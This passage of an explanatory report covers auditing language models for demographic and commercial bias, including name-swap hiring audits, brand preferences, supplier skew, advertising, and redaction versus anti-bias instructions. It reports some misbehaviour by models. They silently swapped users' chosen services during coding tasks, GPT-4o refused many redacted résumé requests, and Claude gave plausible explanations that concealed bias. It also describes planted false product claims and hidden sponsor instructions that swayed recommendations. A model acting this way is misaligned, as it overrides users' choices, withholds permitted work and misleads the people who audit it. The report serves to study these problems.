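That interval may be too narrow for a claim about Japanese names in general. The term w raises or lowers both names in a pair equally, so it cancels out of the difference between them. The effect of gender may be larger for some pairs than for others, and the equation would need another term to let b₁ vary by pair. It would need similar terms to let b₁ vary by résumé and by model.

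### Whether race or sex can change alone

The design seems to assume that an applicant's race or sex can change while the rest of the person stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this assumption is mistaken about what race is. The title refers to a television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy, who is Black, wears makeup to see how New Yorkers treat him as a white man. The makeup changes only a sign of race, although the sketch looks like a perfect experiment because the man underneath is the same. Race in the United States affects medical care, schooling, housing and work from birth, so nobody could have lived Murphy's life as a white man. If race were no more than its signs, Kohler-Hausmann argues, disliking someone for it would be like disliking freckles, and there would be no special reason for the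 law to forbid it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a similar argument against causal diagrams. Interventions require each mechanism in the diagram to be separable from the rest, a property called modularity. In the Berkeley admissions diagram, an arrow runs from sex to choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what makes it a social status. If so, we can't hold those effects fixed while changing sex and still be talking about sex as our society understands it. The objection also applies to the US appeals court's "everything else had been the same" test, which Pearl cites in support of his causal theory, as Phenomenal World (2019) points out.

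The usual reply, which Kohler-Hausmann attributes to James Greiner and Donald Rubin, is to study the decision-maker instead of the applicant. At a definite moment, the experiment changes the race the decision-maker perceives and leaves the applicant's earlier history unchanged. Kohler-Hausmann thinks "signaled race" would be a better name for this treatment, because a researcher controls the signal but not the perception.

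This reply suits language models well, since the tester controls every word of the input. But it narrows the claim in three ways.

In the résumé example from earlier sections, changing the name in the prompt measures the 4 points due to the name, but not any effect of group membership on the applicant's experience before the application.

It also gives up the idea that two candidates with identical credentials are identical. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, imagine a prosecutor reading about two people, one Black and one white, arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black neighborhood of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the location expected for the Black suspect and surprising for the white one. Likewise, the same line on a résumé can mean different things depending on the applicant's name.

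Finally, the tester has to decide which associations belong to the attribute. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite studies in which names typical of Black Americans led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. Suppose a tester adds the same family income to both versions of an application, and the effect of the name disappears. One interpretation is that the model reacted only to class, not to race. Another is that assuming a Black applicant is poor is a form of racial bias, which the tester has removed from the measurement. The data fit both interpretations, so choosing between them is a value judgment, like the choice of causal paths in the previous section.

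Kohler-Hausmann still accepts that audits can provide evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that applicants with the credentials in the study deserve equal treatment. A tester can report the effect of replacing one list of names with another, and argue separately that the effect amounts to racial bias.

The tester should also check that the model recognizes the attribute that the prompt is meant to signal. In most cases, the models that Gaebler and colleagues tested identified the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time. When Keita and colleagues ran this check, the models identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants almost every time, but Native American applicants only 48% of the time and White applicants 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Comparisons with the White versions in that study are therefore partly comparisons between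 a clear signal and a vague one.

### Noise that looks like bias

Suppose a model recommends an interview with probability p₁ for one version of an application and p₀ for the other. If the tester runs each version once, the answers differ with probability

p₁(1 − p₀) + p₀(1 − p₁)

If a model answers yes 50% of the time with either name, the name has no effect, yet the answers differ in half of the pairs. Scoring yes as 1 and no as 0 and averaging the absolute differences gives 0.5, which looks like a large bias. For a model that answers yes 90% of the time with either name, the same calculation gives 0.18, so the more consistent model looks fairer although neither model reacts to the name.

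Keeping the sign of each difference solves the problem for the average effect, because chance differences in opposite directions cancel. Real effects can cancel too, however, as with the sales and engineering jobs in the previous section, so a tester interested in individual applications still needs an unsigned measure. Running each version several times helps, but more slowly than one might expect. With 20 runs per version and no effect, the average absolute difference between the two yes rates is still about 0.13. Squared differences are easier to correct. With n runs per version, their expected value is

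(p₁ − p₀)² + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / n

and the tester can estimate the noise term from the runs and subtract it.

A simpler check is to run the same prompt twice and see how much the answers differ. When Keita and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to recommend jobs, the top-five lists for the male and female versions had an average overlap of 0.372, on a scale where 1 means identical. We can't tell how much of the difference is due to gender without knowing how much two lists for the same prompt overlap, so they ran each prompt twice in a small side experiment.

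Significance tests can mislead as well. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, define a model's bias as 1 minus the p-value of a test for a difference between genders, averaged over pairs of genders. When there is no difference, p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so an unbiased model scores about 0.5 on average, not close to 0 as they expect. The score also depends on the amount of data. If a model answered yes 51.5% of the time for one gender and 48.5% for another, its score would be about 0.66 with 500 answers per gender and 0.997 with 5,000.

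### How many samples a test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about this many independent answers per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Detecting a 3-point difference near 50% takes 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0009, or about 4,400, samples per group. A 1-point difference would take nine times as many. Small tests are therefore often inconclusive. In a side experiment with eight résumés, Keita and colleagues estimated that male names and pronouns raised GPT-4o-mini's salary estimate by $63, with an interval from −$563 to +$729. The full gap between male and female versions was $756 or $899, depending on the role the model played, so names and pronouns could have accounted for none of it or most of it.

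Pairing can reduce the number, if the two answers in a pair usually agree. Gao and colleagues matched 6,006 real job postings with fictitious candidates, making 24,024 pairs with one Black and one White name, and asked 14 models for a yes or no. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, favoring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 points. McNemar's test, which asks whether the disagreements are split more unevenly than chance would explain, uses only those 1,396 pairs:

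χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Because only 5.8% of pairs disagree, about 500 pairs would be enough to detect a 3-point gap. If the answers were independent draws near 50%, about half of the pairs would disagree, and detecting the gap would again require about 4,400 pairs.

At temperature zero, though, the model gives the more probable answer, so a name that moves the probability of a yes from 49% to 51% changes the decision, while one that moves it from 60% to 95% does not. The result applies to a product that runs at the same setting, and may not hold for one that samples its answers. When a model's interface gives the probability of "yes", comparing those probabilities avoids both the sampling noise and the 50% threshold.

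The sample-size rule also assumes independent answers, which repeated runs of the same résumé don't provide. Suppose a tester gets 4,400 answers per group by running 44 résumés 100 times each, and the true effect varies between résumés with a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of the average effect is then about 1.8 points, compared with 1.1 for 4,400 different résumés. More runs of the same 44 could never bring it below 1.5. Gao and colleagues had a similar problem because each posting appeared in four pairs, so they resampled whole postings when they computed their intervals. Gaebler and colleagues likewise grouped the versions made from each real application.

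### Scoring the answers

A paragraph of advice is harder to score than a yes or a salary, so many testers use another language model to judge it. In *BiasCause*, Xie, Yin and colleagues (2025) used Gemini models to judge answers to questions that invite stereotypes. The judge's labels matched the researchers' hand labels on 97.8% of one model's answers. On the harder task of sorting the reasoning into seven types, a judge's labels matched theirs 91.4% of the time.

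The effect of such errors depends on how they are distributed between the groups. If a judge wrongly reverses 2.2% of yes labels and 2.2% of no labels in each group, a true gap of 3 points shrinks to about 2.9. If all the errors instead fall on one of two equally large groups and turn a no into a yes, overall agreement is still 97.8%, but the judge creates a gap of 4.4 points where none existed. The tester should therefore check the judge separately for each group, and remove names and pronouns from the answers before judging them if the text still makes sense.

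Automatic word counts need similar care. Keita and colleagues also had the models write short recommendations and counted the adjectives that express warmth. When GPT-4o-mini wrote as an ordinary recruiter, the male-coded wording reduced the share of these adjectives by 3.59 points. Much of the apparent difference came from the model repeating the résumé. After the researchers removed adjectives that appeared in only one of the two sets of wording, the reduction was 0.48 points and no longer significant.

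### Choosing the contexts

An average effect applies to the prompts used to measure it. Gaebler and colleagues varied their prompts by translating the instructions into another language and back to reword them, leaving out the interview transcripts, and moving the job from a racially diverse Texas district to a mostly White one in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 continued to favor women and minority candidates. Yet Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favored men and White candidates for entry-level jobs at large companies. The studies differ in jobs, materials, answer format and possibly model version, so comparing them doesn't show which difference reversed the result.

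This also complicates Gao and colleagues' main conclusion, that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. None of the 13 models they tested from 2024 or later significantly favored White names, and nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points (seven after a correction for testing 14 models). This is strong evidence that newer models rarely favor White names in this task. But GPT-3.5-turbo was their only model from 2023, so the evidence that older models generally favored White names is much weaker.

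The direction of the bias may differ again outside hiring. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* includes the abstract of an audit in which models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical ones. A bank could not have learned this from a test on résumés. Testing with short, artificial prompts is also not enough, because realistic details can bring back a bias that an instruction seemed to have removed.

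Even within hiring, the measured effect depends on what the model is asked. Gerszberg and colleagues gave several older models 120 résumés and asked separately whether to hire the candidate and how much to pay. Across the models, women were 14% more likely to receive an offer, but most of the models offered them less money than men with the same résumé. An employer that uses a model for both decisions would have to test both for bias.

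## Defining commercial bias: brands, suppliers and paid influence

A tester can swap the brand on a product as easily as the name on a résumé. The result is harder to judge, because shoppers often have good reasons to care about brands. A model can also favor a company that the prompt doesn't mention, or one that has paid for the favor. "The model favors Google" could therefore be a claim about any of these quantities:

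- The name effect is how much more often a model recommends a product under a well-known name than under an unknown one.
- Supplier skew is how far a supplier's share of the output departs from a target when the user hasn't asked for any supplier.
- Commercial influence is how much a payment, or another action taken for commercial gain, changes the output.

### The effect of a brand name

For a product with specifications s,

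name effect = P(recommend | do(name=known), s) − P(recommend | do(name=unknown), s)

Chu and Hou (2026) measured something close to this in *Incumbent Advantage*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from brands they invented. All ten had the same active ingredients, price, 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. The model had to recommend one to a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin. The models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials, which covered four kinds of product in English and Chinese.

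The researchers' index divides the real brand's share of recommendations by the share it would get by chance. Here the index is 100% divided by 10%, or 10, the highest possible value for a list of ten. The maximum for a list of two would be 2, so the index can't be used to compare lists of different lengths. If the product would have won one time in ten under an invented name, the name effect is 90 percentage points. But each product also had its own short, neutral description, so the products differed in slightly more than their names. Swapping the names while leaving the descriptions in place would separate the effect of the name from that of the description.

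Chu and Hou compared one real brand with one invented brand at a time, giving each either good or bad specifications. The preference almost disappeared when the rival was clearly better.

| Real brand's specifications | Invented brand's specifications | Real brand wins |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 96.6% |
| Bad | Bad | 96.7% |
| Good | Bad | 95.8% |
| Bad | Good | 3.0% |

The worse product was chosen 3.0% of the time with the famous name and 4.2% of the time with the invented one. The name therefore had almost no effect when the specifications clearly differed, but it determined nearly every choice when they were the same.

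The researchers then gave the invented brand an advantage in one specification at a time. With a rating 0.1 stars higher, it won 64.3% of the time on average, up from 6.0% with equal ratings. They estimate that it would win half the time with an advantage of 0.075 stars, but they got this figure by drawing a straight line between those two results, so the true threshold could be anywhere below 0.1. The effect of the 0.1-star advantage also varied widely between models. The invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. With larger rating advantages, its share with Claude leveled off at 42.5%, still less than half.

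Chu and Hou also report that brand explained 1.2% of the variation in the models' rankings, compared with 82.4% for specifications. The name effect can still be large, because these percentages depend on how much the specifications vary. The test included very good and very bad products, which the models ranked much the same way under any name. Among products of medium quality, real brands had an average rank of 1.5 out of ten and invented brands 5.6.

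The effect can also differ between a model and a product built on it. In a small test, the researchers added a search step that gave the model only the five products whose descriptions best matched the shopper's request. The real brand was never among those five, so its share of recommendations fell from 100% to zero. When the search step gave the model all ten products, the share returned to 100%.

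### When a brand name is evidence of quality

A shopper who chooses CeraVe over nine unknown brands with the same rating is not obviously making a mistake. Skin cream is hard to judge before use, so a brand's good reputation is useful information. Chu and Hou acknowledge that their experiment measures the combined effect of everything a model has learned about a brand, including its products, its endorsements and what customers think of it. They leave it to future work to separate this knowledge from mere familiarity with the name.

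A model can also choose the same brand every time without assigning a high probability to that brand being the best. If it estimates a 55% chance that CeraVe is the better of two creams, recommending CeraVe to everyone is the best policy for the users. This may still be bad for the market, since a new company with an equally good cream would never get a customer through the model.

The size of the advantage needed to beat the famous brand is a better measure of how strong the preference is. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, a tenth of a star was usually enough, so whatever the name conveyed can't have counted for much. This is consistent with the name being weak evidence of quality, but also with a preference for familiar names. Chu and Hou found the same complete preference for Anker charging cables and Duracell batteries, whose specifications are easier to compare, so the pattern isn't limited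 to skincare. But an Anker cable might also last longer than an unknown one with the same rating.

Another possible explanation is that models avoid names they have never seen. Chu and Hou reject it because a small advantage was enough to overcome the preference, and because Duracell was easier to beat than Anker. The first argument rules out only a large penalty for unknown names, since a small penalty could still break a tie.

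The disagreement is about the causal path from a brand's name to the recommendation. An effect seems acceptable if it runs through accurate beliefs about quality, but not if it runs through familiarity alone. Batteries would be a good way to test which path is at work, because a laboratory can measure how long they last. A tester could ask a model to choose between real brands, some famous and some obscure, first by name alone and then with the laboratory results in the prompt. If the names carry information about quality, the model's preferences among equally famous brands should follow the results, and most of the name effect should vanish once the prompt includes them. If the model still prefers the famous brand when the results are equal, familiarity becomes the likelier explanation, although the name might also convey something the laboratory didn't measure, such as the risk of leaks.

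A more decisive experiment would control what the model learns. Researchers could train copies of a model on made-up articles in which one invented brand appears often but without praise, while another appears rarely but does well in product tests. Swapping the two names in half of the copies would cancel any effect of the names. If the copies then recommended the frequently mentioned brand, they would be responding to familiarity.

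Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, design shopping tasks in which the best product meets every requirement in the user's request and each of the others misses exactly one. They then rewrite one of the weaker products so that it falsely claims to come from a prestigious brand. They report that this and other kinds of misleading claims often swayed leading models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

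This design makes mistakes easy to recognize, but when the brand is one of the user's requirements, changing it may change which product is best. The researchers' "bias success rate" also counts every time the model picks the altered product, even if it would have picked it anyway. To measure the effect of the name, a tester has to subtract the rate at which the model chose that product before the change.

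### Which supplier a model chooses

A programmer who asks for code that transcribes speech might not say which company's service to use, but the code has to use one. When the prompt names no supplier, the tester has none to change and can measure only skew, as with the Apple logos in pictures of laptops.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, tested seven models on programming tasks from 30 areas, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting. They measured how concentrated the choices were with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. If n suppliers appear x₁, x₂, …, xₙ times, in order from least to most frequent, then

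Gini index = Σ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

For example, if five suppliers appear 5, 5, 10, 20 and 60 times, the index is 0.5. It would be 0 if they all appeared equally often and 0.8 if only one of them appeared. The median in the study was 0.80, but some areas had more than five suppliers, so their maximum was higher than 0.8. In speech recognition, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's answers used Google's services.

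The index measures concentration, but not which supplier benefits. If Google and Microsoft swapped shares, it would stay the same. It also treats equal shares as the target, although some services have few users or do the job badly. Market share is another possible target. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that puts Amazon's share of the cloud market at 32% and Microsoft's at 23%. In the models' code for cloud hosting, Amazon's share was just over 30% and Microsoft's was 2%. Measured against the market, Amazon's share was about right and Microsoft's was 21 points too low. Equal shares among five or more suppliers would give each at most 20%, which makes Amazon's share at least 10 points too high. The researchers' prompts also asked for "open-source services", which may have put some suppliers at a disadvantage.

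Models sometimes replaced a supplier that the user had chosen. One of the researchers had asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug a program that used a speech service called Dragonfly, and the model rewrote it to use Google's paid service instead. The team then gave the models existing code and asked them to debug, translate or otherwise change it. In 571,057 answers, the models replaced the original service with another supplier's 2.0% of the time. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 405B to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the average rate, a programmer who made 50 such requests would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one replacement. Most people would probably miss the change, since 87% of the participants in a separate test didn't notice.

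However, not every replacement reflects a preference. One of the two tasks with the most replacements was translating Python code into Java, and some Python libraries may have no Java version. Microsoft supplied 11.5% of the services the models replaced, more than any other company, but that figure depends partly on how many prompts contained Microsoft services. A causal test would put each supplier's service into otherwise similar code and compare how often the model replaces each one.

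Gemini preferred Google's services in 8 of the 15 areas where Google, Amazon and Microsoft all had one. That might look like loyalty to its maker, but Meta's Llama also preferred Google to Amazon. To allow for preferences that models share, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, compared ten models with three from companies that had no known tie to any of the suppliers in the test:

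excess preference = P(uses maker's services | maker's model) − P(uses the same services | comparison models)

Six of the ten models had a statistically significant excess preference for their maker's services, and the excess was larger when models worked as agents. The table shows the excess in percentage points for the three models with the largest effects, when writing a single piece of code and when working as agents to build a ten-file project.

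| Model | Single piece of code | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | +7.9 | +18.2 |

(For OpenAI's models, the researchers also counted Microsoft's services, because the two companies are partners.)

The comparison removes the advantage that a popular service has with every model, but it is not an intervention, because the models differ in many ways besides who made them. Catal and colleagues therefore say their results do not show causal self-preferencing.

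In one follow-up test, they did intervene, by choosing the supplier used in a project's first file and having the model write the rest. The model mostly used the same supplier in the later files, although their tasks did not depend on it, and did so more often when the supplier was the model's own maker.

### Commercial influence

A preference for a maker's services may come from the training data without anybody intending it. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, ask what happens when somebody acts on a system for commercial gain. They define the influence of such an action, π, on the chance that the system recommends product x as

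P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here u stands for the user's preferences, c for the context (such as the conversation so far), and ∅ for no intervention. The action might be a hidden instruction to mention a sponsor or a change in how the system ranks the documents it retrieves. An advertiser may pay for the action, or the platform may take it to promote its own products.

Outsiders can also influence a system by changing the text it reads. In another experiment, Chu and Hou added a false claim to the invented brand's description that dermatologists had helped develop the product and a clinical trial had confirmed that it worked. The invented brand then beat the real one 73.3% of the time, compared with about 4% without the claim, although the specifications were the same. Qiu and Mei point out that the three sources of influence call for different responses: disclosure for paid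 advertising, antitrust enforcement for self-promotion, and better security against outsiders.

They also sort commercial influence into four tiers, according to what the intervention changes.

| Tier | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertising | The product in the answer | An assistant names a sponsor's treadmill |
| Content framing | The category or point of view that the answer emphasizes | It advises buying a treadmill, and the leading manufacturer has paid for that advice |
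| Behavioral redirection | What the user or agent does next | A travel agent program searches Expedia instead of Booking.com |
| Preference shaping | What the user wants in the future | Repeated answers make a brand seem like the natural choice |

The later tiers are harder to detect. For content framing, Qiu and Mei write the chance of a recommendation as a sum over product categories, X:

P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | X, u, c) P(X | u, c)

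Suppose an assistant suggests a treadmill in 20% of its answers about getting fit, and half of those answers name brand T. Brand T then appears in 10% of all the answers. If T's maker pays to raise the share of answers that suggest a treadmill to 50%, T appears in 25%. An auditor who looked only at the answers that suggest one would find T in half of them before and after the payment, and would conclude that the payment had no effect.

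For a commercial intervention to be trustworthy, Qiu and Mei require that it be ethically permissible and pass three practical tests:

- Identification: users, auditors or regulators can tell that an intervention happened and which part of the process it affected.
- Estimation: it is possible to work out what the answer, action or user's state of mind would have been without it.
- Contestability: users or auditors can discount, refuse or reverse its effects.

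Even product advertising can fail the first test. Qiu and Mei cite a study in which 49% of users did not detect advertisements in a chatbot's answers. A label would help with identification but not with estimation, because it doesn't show what the assistant would otherwise have recommended. Users may have more power over contestability than they realize. *Just Ask for a Table*, a 2026 study of twelve models, found that adding thirty tokens to the user's prompt removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations, though it names harmful sponsored products as an important exception.

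### The baseline problem

Commercial influence compares a system with itself, so it can be zero even when the system's recommendations are heavily skewed. Adding and subtracting the share without payment shows how the two quantities are related:

skew with payment = commercial influence + skew without payment

Suppose ten equally good products compete and the target is 10% each. (The numbers are invented, apart from the 100% share, which is what the famous brands got in Chu and Hou's test.)

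| Who pays | Share without payment | Share with payment | Commercial influence | Skew with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous brand | 100% | 100% | 0 | +90 |
| Newcomer | 0% | 10% | +10 | 0 |

An audit needs to report both commercial influence and the skew that exists without payment. An auditor who looked only for commercial influence would object to the newcomer's share but miss that the famous brand's market is closed to newcomers. Looking only at skew would reveal that problem but miss the newcomer's paid influence, which misleads users who don't know about the payment.

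A definition of commercial bias also has to specify what "no intervention" means. Turning off a sponsor's hidden instruction doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps anything it learned from marketing material during training. A famous brand usually owes part of its fame to past advertising, so the baseline may already include commercial influence. Removing that influence would require retraining on different data, and someone would have to decide which data counted as commercial. Qiu and Mei list defining a neutral baseline as an open problem, because commercial framing and a model's existing biases both affect what an answer emphasizes and leaves out.

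### What the assistants' makers say about advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By October 21, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. People on the Free and Go plans may see labeled advertisements below an answer, according to the company's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI is also testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. The conversation and the advertisers' bids help determine which advertisement a user sees.

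The page also states that "Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers", that ads run on separate systems and that ChatGPT has no access to them unless the user shares one. In a causal diagram, arrows would run from the conversation to both the advertisement and the answer, but not from the advertisement to the answer. Outsiders could partly test this, because people on the Free plan can turn advertisements off in return for lower usage limits and fewer features. A tester could randomly assign new Free accounts to have advertisements on or off, send them all the same prompts and compare the recommendations, provided both groups used the same model. This would not reveal any influence that reached every account, for example through training.

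Anthropic, which makes Claude, has ruled out advertising. In *Claude is a space to think*, the company promises no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers and no product placements that users didn't ask for. It argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to maximize the time people spend with Claude, and that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company depends on the revenue. The causal path here is slower, running from revenue to the company's product decisions and then to the answers. OpenAI says that it does not optimize for time spent. Anthropic leaves room to change its policy, saying it would be transparent about its reasons if it needed to revisit it.

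Qiu and Mei reviewed the official pages of other assistants in May 2026:

- Microsoft said that advertisements in Copilot appear below the answer.
- Google said that they can appear above or below its AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and in some markets within them.
- Perplexity said that companies cannot pay to appear among its related products.
- Meta said that conversations with its AI may affect the advertisements people see on its other services, but did not disclose any paid placement in the conversations themselves.

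Such policies can change quickly. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI had changed its rules for ChatGPT advertisements four times between March and August.

A ban on advertising does not remove the name effect. Claude has the strictest advertising policy of these assistants, yet in Chu and Hou's rating test it was the model least likely to choose a better-rated rival over the famous brand.

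## Hiding an attribute or telling the model to ignore it

A company that finds that a name affects its model's answers can change the prompt in two simple ways. It can delete the name before the model receives the text (redaction), or it can keep the name and add an instruction to ignore it. Both are input interventions, but they act differently on the causal path from name to output.

Redaction cuts the path at its start. As with the firm that deleted names before scoring résumés, the model receives the same text whatever the name was, so the name has no effect. With an instruction, the prompts for different names still differ. Whether the name matters then depends on how the model responds to the extra sentence, and the only way to find out is to measure:

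change in effect = (effect of the name with the instruction) − (effect of the name without it)

Statisticians call this an interaction. In the résumé example, a group B name lowered the score by 4 points. If an instruction reduced the drop to 3 points, the interaction would be +1 point and three-quarters of the bias would remain.

### Both remedies on Japanese résumés

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested both remedies on Japanese-style résumés, where female names raised scores by 0.162 points on a ten-point scale. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 60 real, anonymized American résumés, half from finance and half from healthcare, as *rirekisho*, the standard Japanese format. Five models scored each résumé for a higher-status job (finance manager or doctor) and a lower-status one (secretary or nurse), under 12 male and 12 female names. The name was visible in one condition, visible with an instruction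 to ignore it in another, and replaced by a placeholder in the third. The study used 43,200 calls in total (60 résumés × 2 jobs × 24 names × 5 models × 3 conditions).

The instruction, written in Japanese, told the model to "completely disregard the candidate's name and gender", not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only the skills, experience and achievements in the résumé. The table gives the effect of a female name as an effect size, which is the average difference between the female and male scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

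| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.383 | +0.287 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.310 | +0.242 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.153 | +0.081 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.072 (not significant) | +0.125 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an effect size of +0.343 without the instruction, and its preference for female names remained significant with it.

Across the five models, the average gap went from 0.162 to 0.137 points. The researchers conclude that the instruction produced no meaningful reduction, and the estimated interaction, −0.023 points, is not statistically significant. But its confidence interval runs from −0.068 to +0.021, so the true change could be anything from a cut of about 40% to a small increase. They also write that the instruction failed to reduce the bias in any of the models, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where the effect fell by 22 to 47%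 in three models and rose in Llama. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.08, so chance could explain any one of these changes. The results do rule out that this instruction removed the bias. The researchers tested only one wording and acknowledge that another might do better.

For redaction, they used OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-source program that finds personal details in text, and it caught every name. According to their model of the scores, a visible female name raised the score by 0.139 points, and redaction reduced that effect by 0.135 points. Redaction was bound to produce this result, because without the names the "male" and "female" prompts were identical. Even at temperature zero, though, the models scored the two prompts differently in 17% of these identical pairs. A more informative finding is that average scores hardly changed when the names were removed.

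These estimates leave out GPT-4o, which refused 42% of the redacted requests. The researchers attribute the refusals to the placeholder, which described the candidate as a private person and triggered the model's safety filter. An employer that hadn't checked for refusals would have lost those evaluations, and if refusals were more common for some kinds of résumé than for others, redaction would have created a new bias. A label such as "Candidate 12" might avoid the problem, but the study used only one placeholder.

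### Equal answers and blind answers

Telling a model to ignore an attribute can make its answers more equal across groups and still be a poor substitute for redacting the attribute. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compares the answers models gave when told to ignore information with the answers the same models gave when they did not have it.

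The researchers used 65 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions, covering two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, plus a blind version that left out race and gender and used "they". For each answer, they recorded the log-odds of yes, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of yes compared with no. The table shows the average distance from the log-odds in the blind version.

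| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The three instructions partly narrowed the gaps between groups, but both models still favored Black people under all of them. Every instruction also moved the answers further from the blind ones. The models sometimes overcorrected. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favored men by 0.67 with no instruction, and favored women by 1.95 when it was told to answer as if it did not know the applicant's race and gender. All three instructions also made Qwen more likely to say yes overall.

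Log-odds can make these changes look more important than they are. A shift of 3.85 raises a 50% chance of yes to 98%, which would often change the decision, but raises a 99% chance only to 99.98%. The averages therefore don't show how many decisions the instructions would reverse.

Putting a redacted copy of the scenario into the same conversation was not enough either. The differences between groups were no longer significant, but the answers were still 3.81 and 7.25 away from the blind ones, apparently because the models could still see the original. Sending the question to a fresh copy of the model in a separate call worked better. The researchers gave each model a tool for doing this. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%, but a "he" or "she" remained in 33% of GPT-4.1's questions and 78% of Qwen's. When the researchers supplied a fresh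 copy's answer to a properly redacted question, both models mostly adopted it, and the significant group differences disappeared. A developer can take these choices away from the model by having a program redact the prompt and using the answer directly.

### Instructions in realistic prompts

Anti-bias instructions have worked well in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) reproduced this result and then added the kind of detail a real employer would include.

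The experiment used about 110 résumés from information technology, with names and pronouns that signaled whether the candidate was Black or White and male or female. The model had to decide whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions: a reminder that discrimination is illegal, an emphatic warning against favoring or penalizing any group, advice to check for hidden assumptions, or several paragraphs on fair hiring. The realistic prompts also gave the employer's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some of them added that only candidates in roughly the top 10% should get an interview.

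With the simple prompts, the four open-weight models selected Black and White candidates for interviews at rates that differed by at most 2 percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. When the prompts included details about Meta, one of these models (Mistral Small 24B) favored Black candidates by almost 12 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored them by 7 to 9 points. The models also usually favored women over men, though generally by less. The largest gap under any single instruction was 15 points. Gao and colleagues found gaps in the same direction in most of the newer models they audited.

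Meta's careers page includes passages about diversity, which might have encouraged these preferences. But the gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages. The gaps also appeared with company details from General Motors and Palantir.

The results of the simple and realistic prompts differ partly because the models were more selective with the realistic ones. In the simple prompts, Mistral accepted 86% of White and 88% of Black candidates. With Meta's details added, it accepted 34% and 46%. When almost everyone gets an interview, the percentages can't differ much, so odds make a fairer comparison. A Black candidate's odds of an interview were 1.19 times a White candidate's in the simple prompts and 1.63 times in the realistic ones. Had the ratio stayed at 1.19, the gap at the lower acceptance rate would have been about 4 points. The company details therefore strengthened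 the preference, but even if they hadn't, the simple test would have understated the gap. A firm that interviews few applicants should test its prompts at a similarly low acceptance rate.

### Asking for reasons

Another common idea is to have the model explain its reasoning, on the theory that this leads to more careful decisions. When Karvonen and Marks asked for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer, the racial gaps with Meta's details mostly disappeared, though GPT-4o still favored Black candidates by about 4 points. Adding the top-10% rule brought back gaps of 5 to 8 points.

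Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case, it wrote that a military background showed discipline and recommended an interview for "Tamika Williams". For "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, it cited that background as a reason why he might not be among the best applicants. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, so an auditor would have to compare the two to notice the bias.

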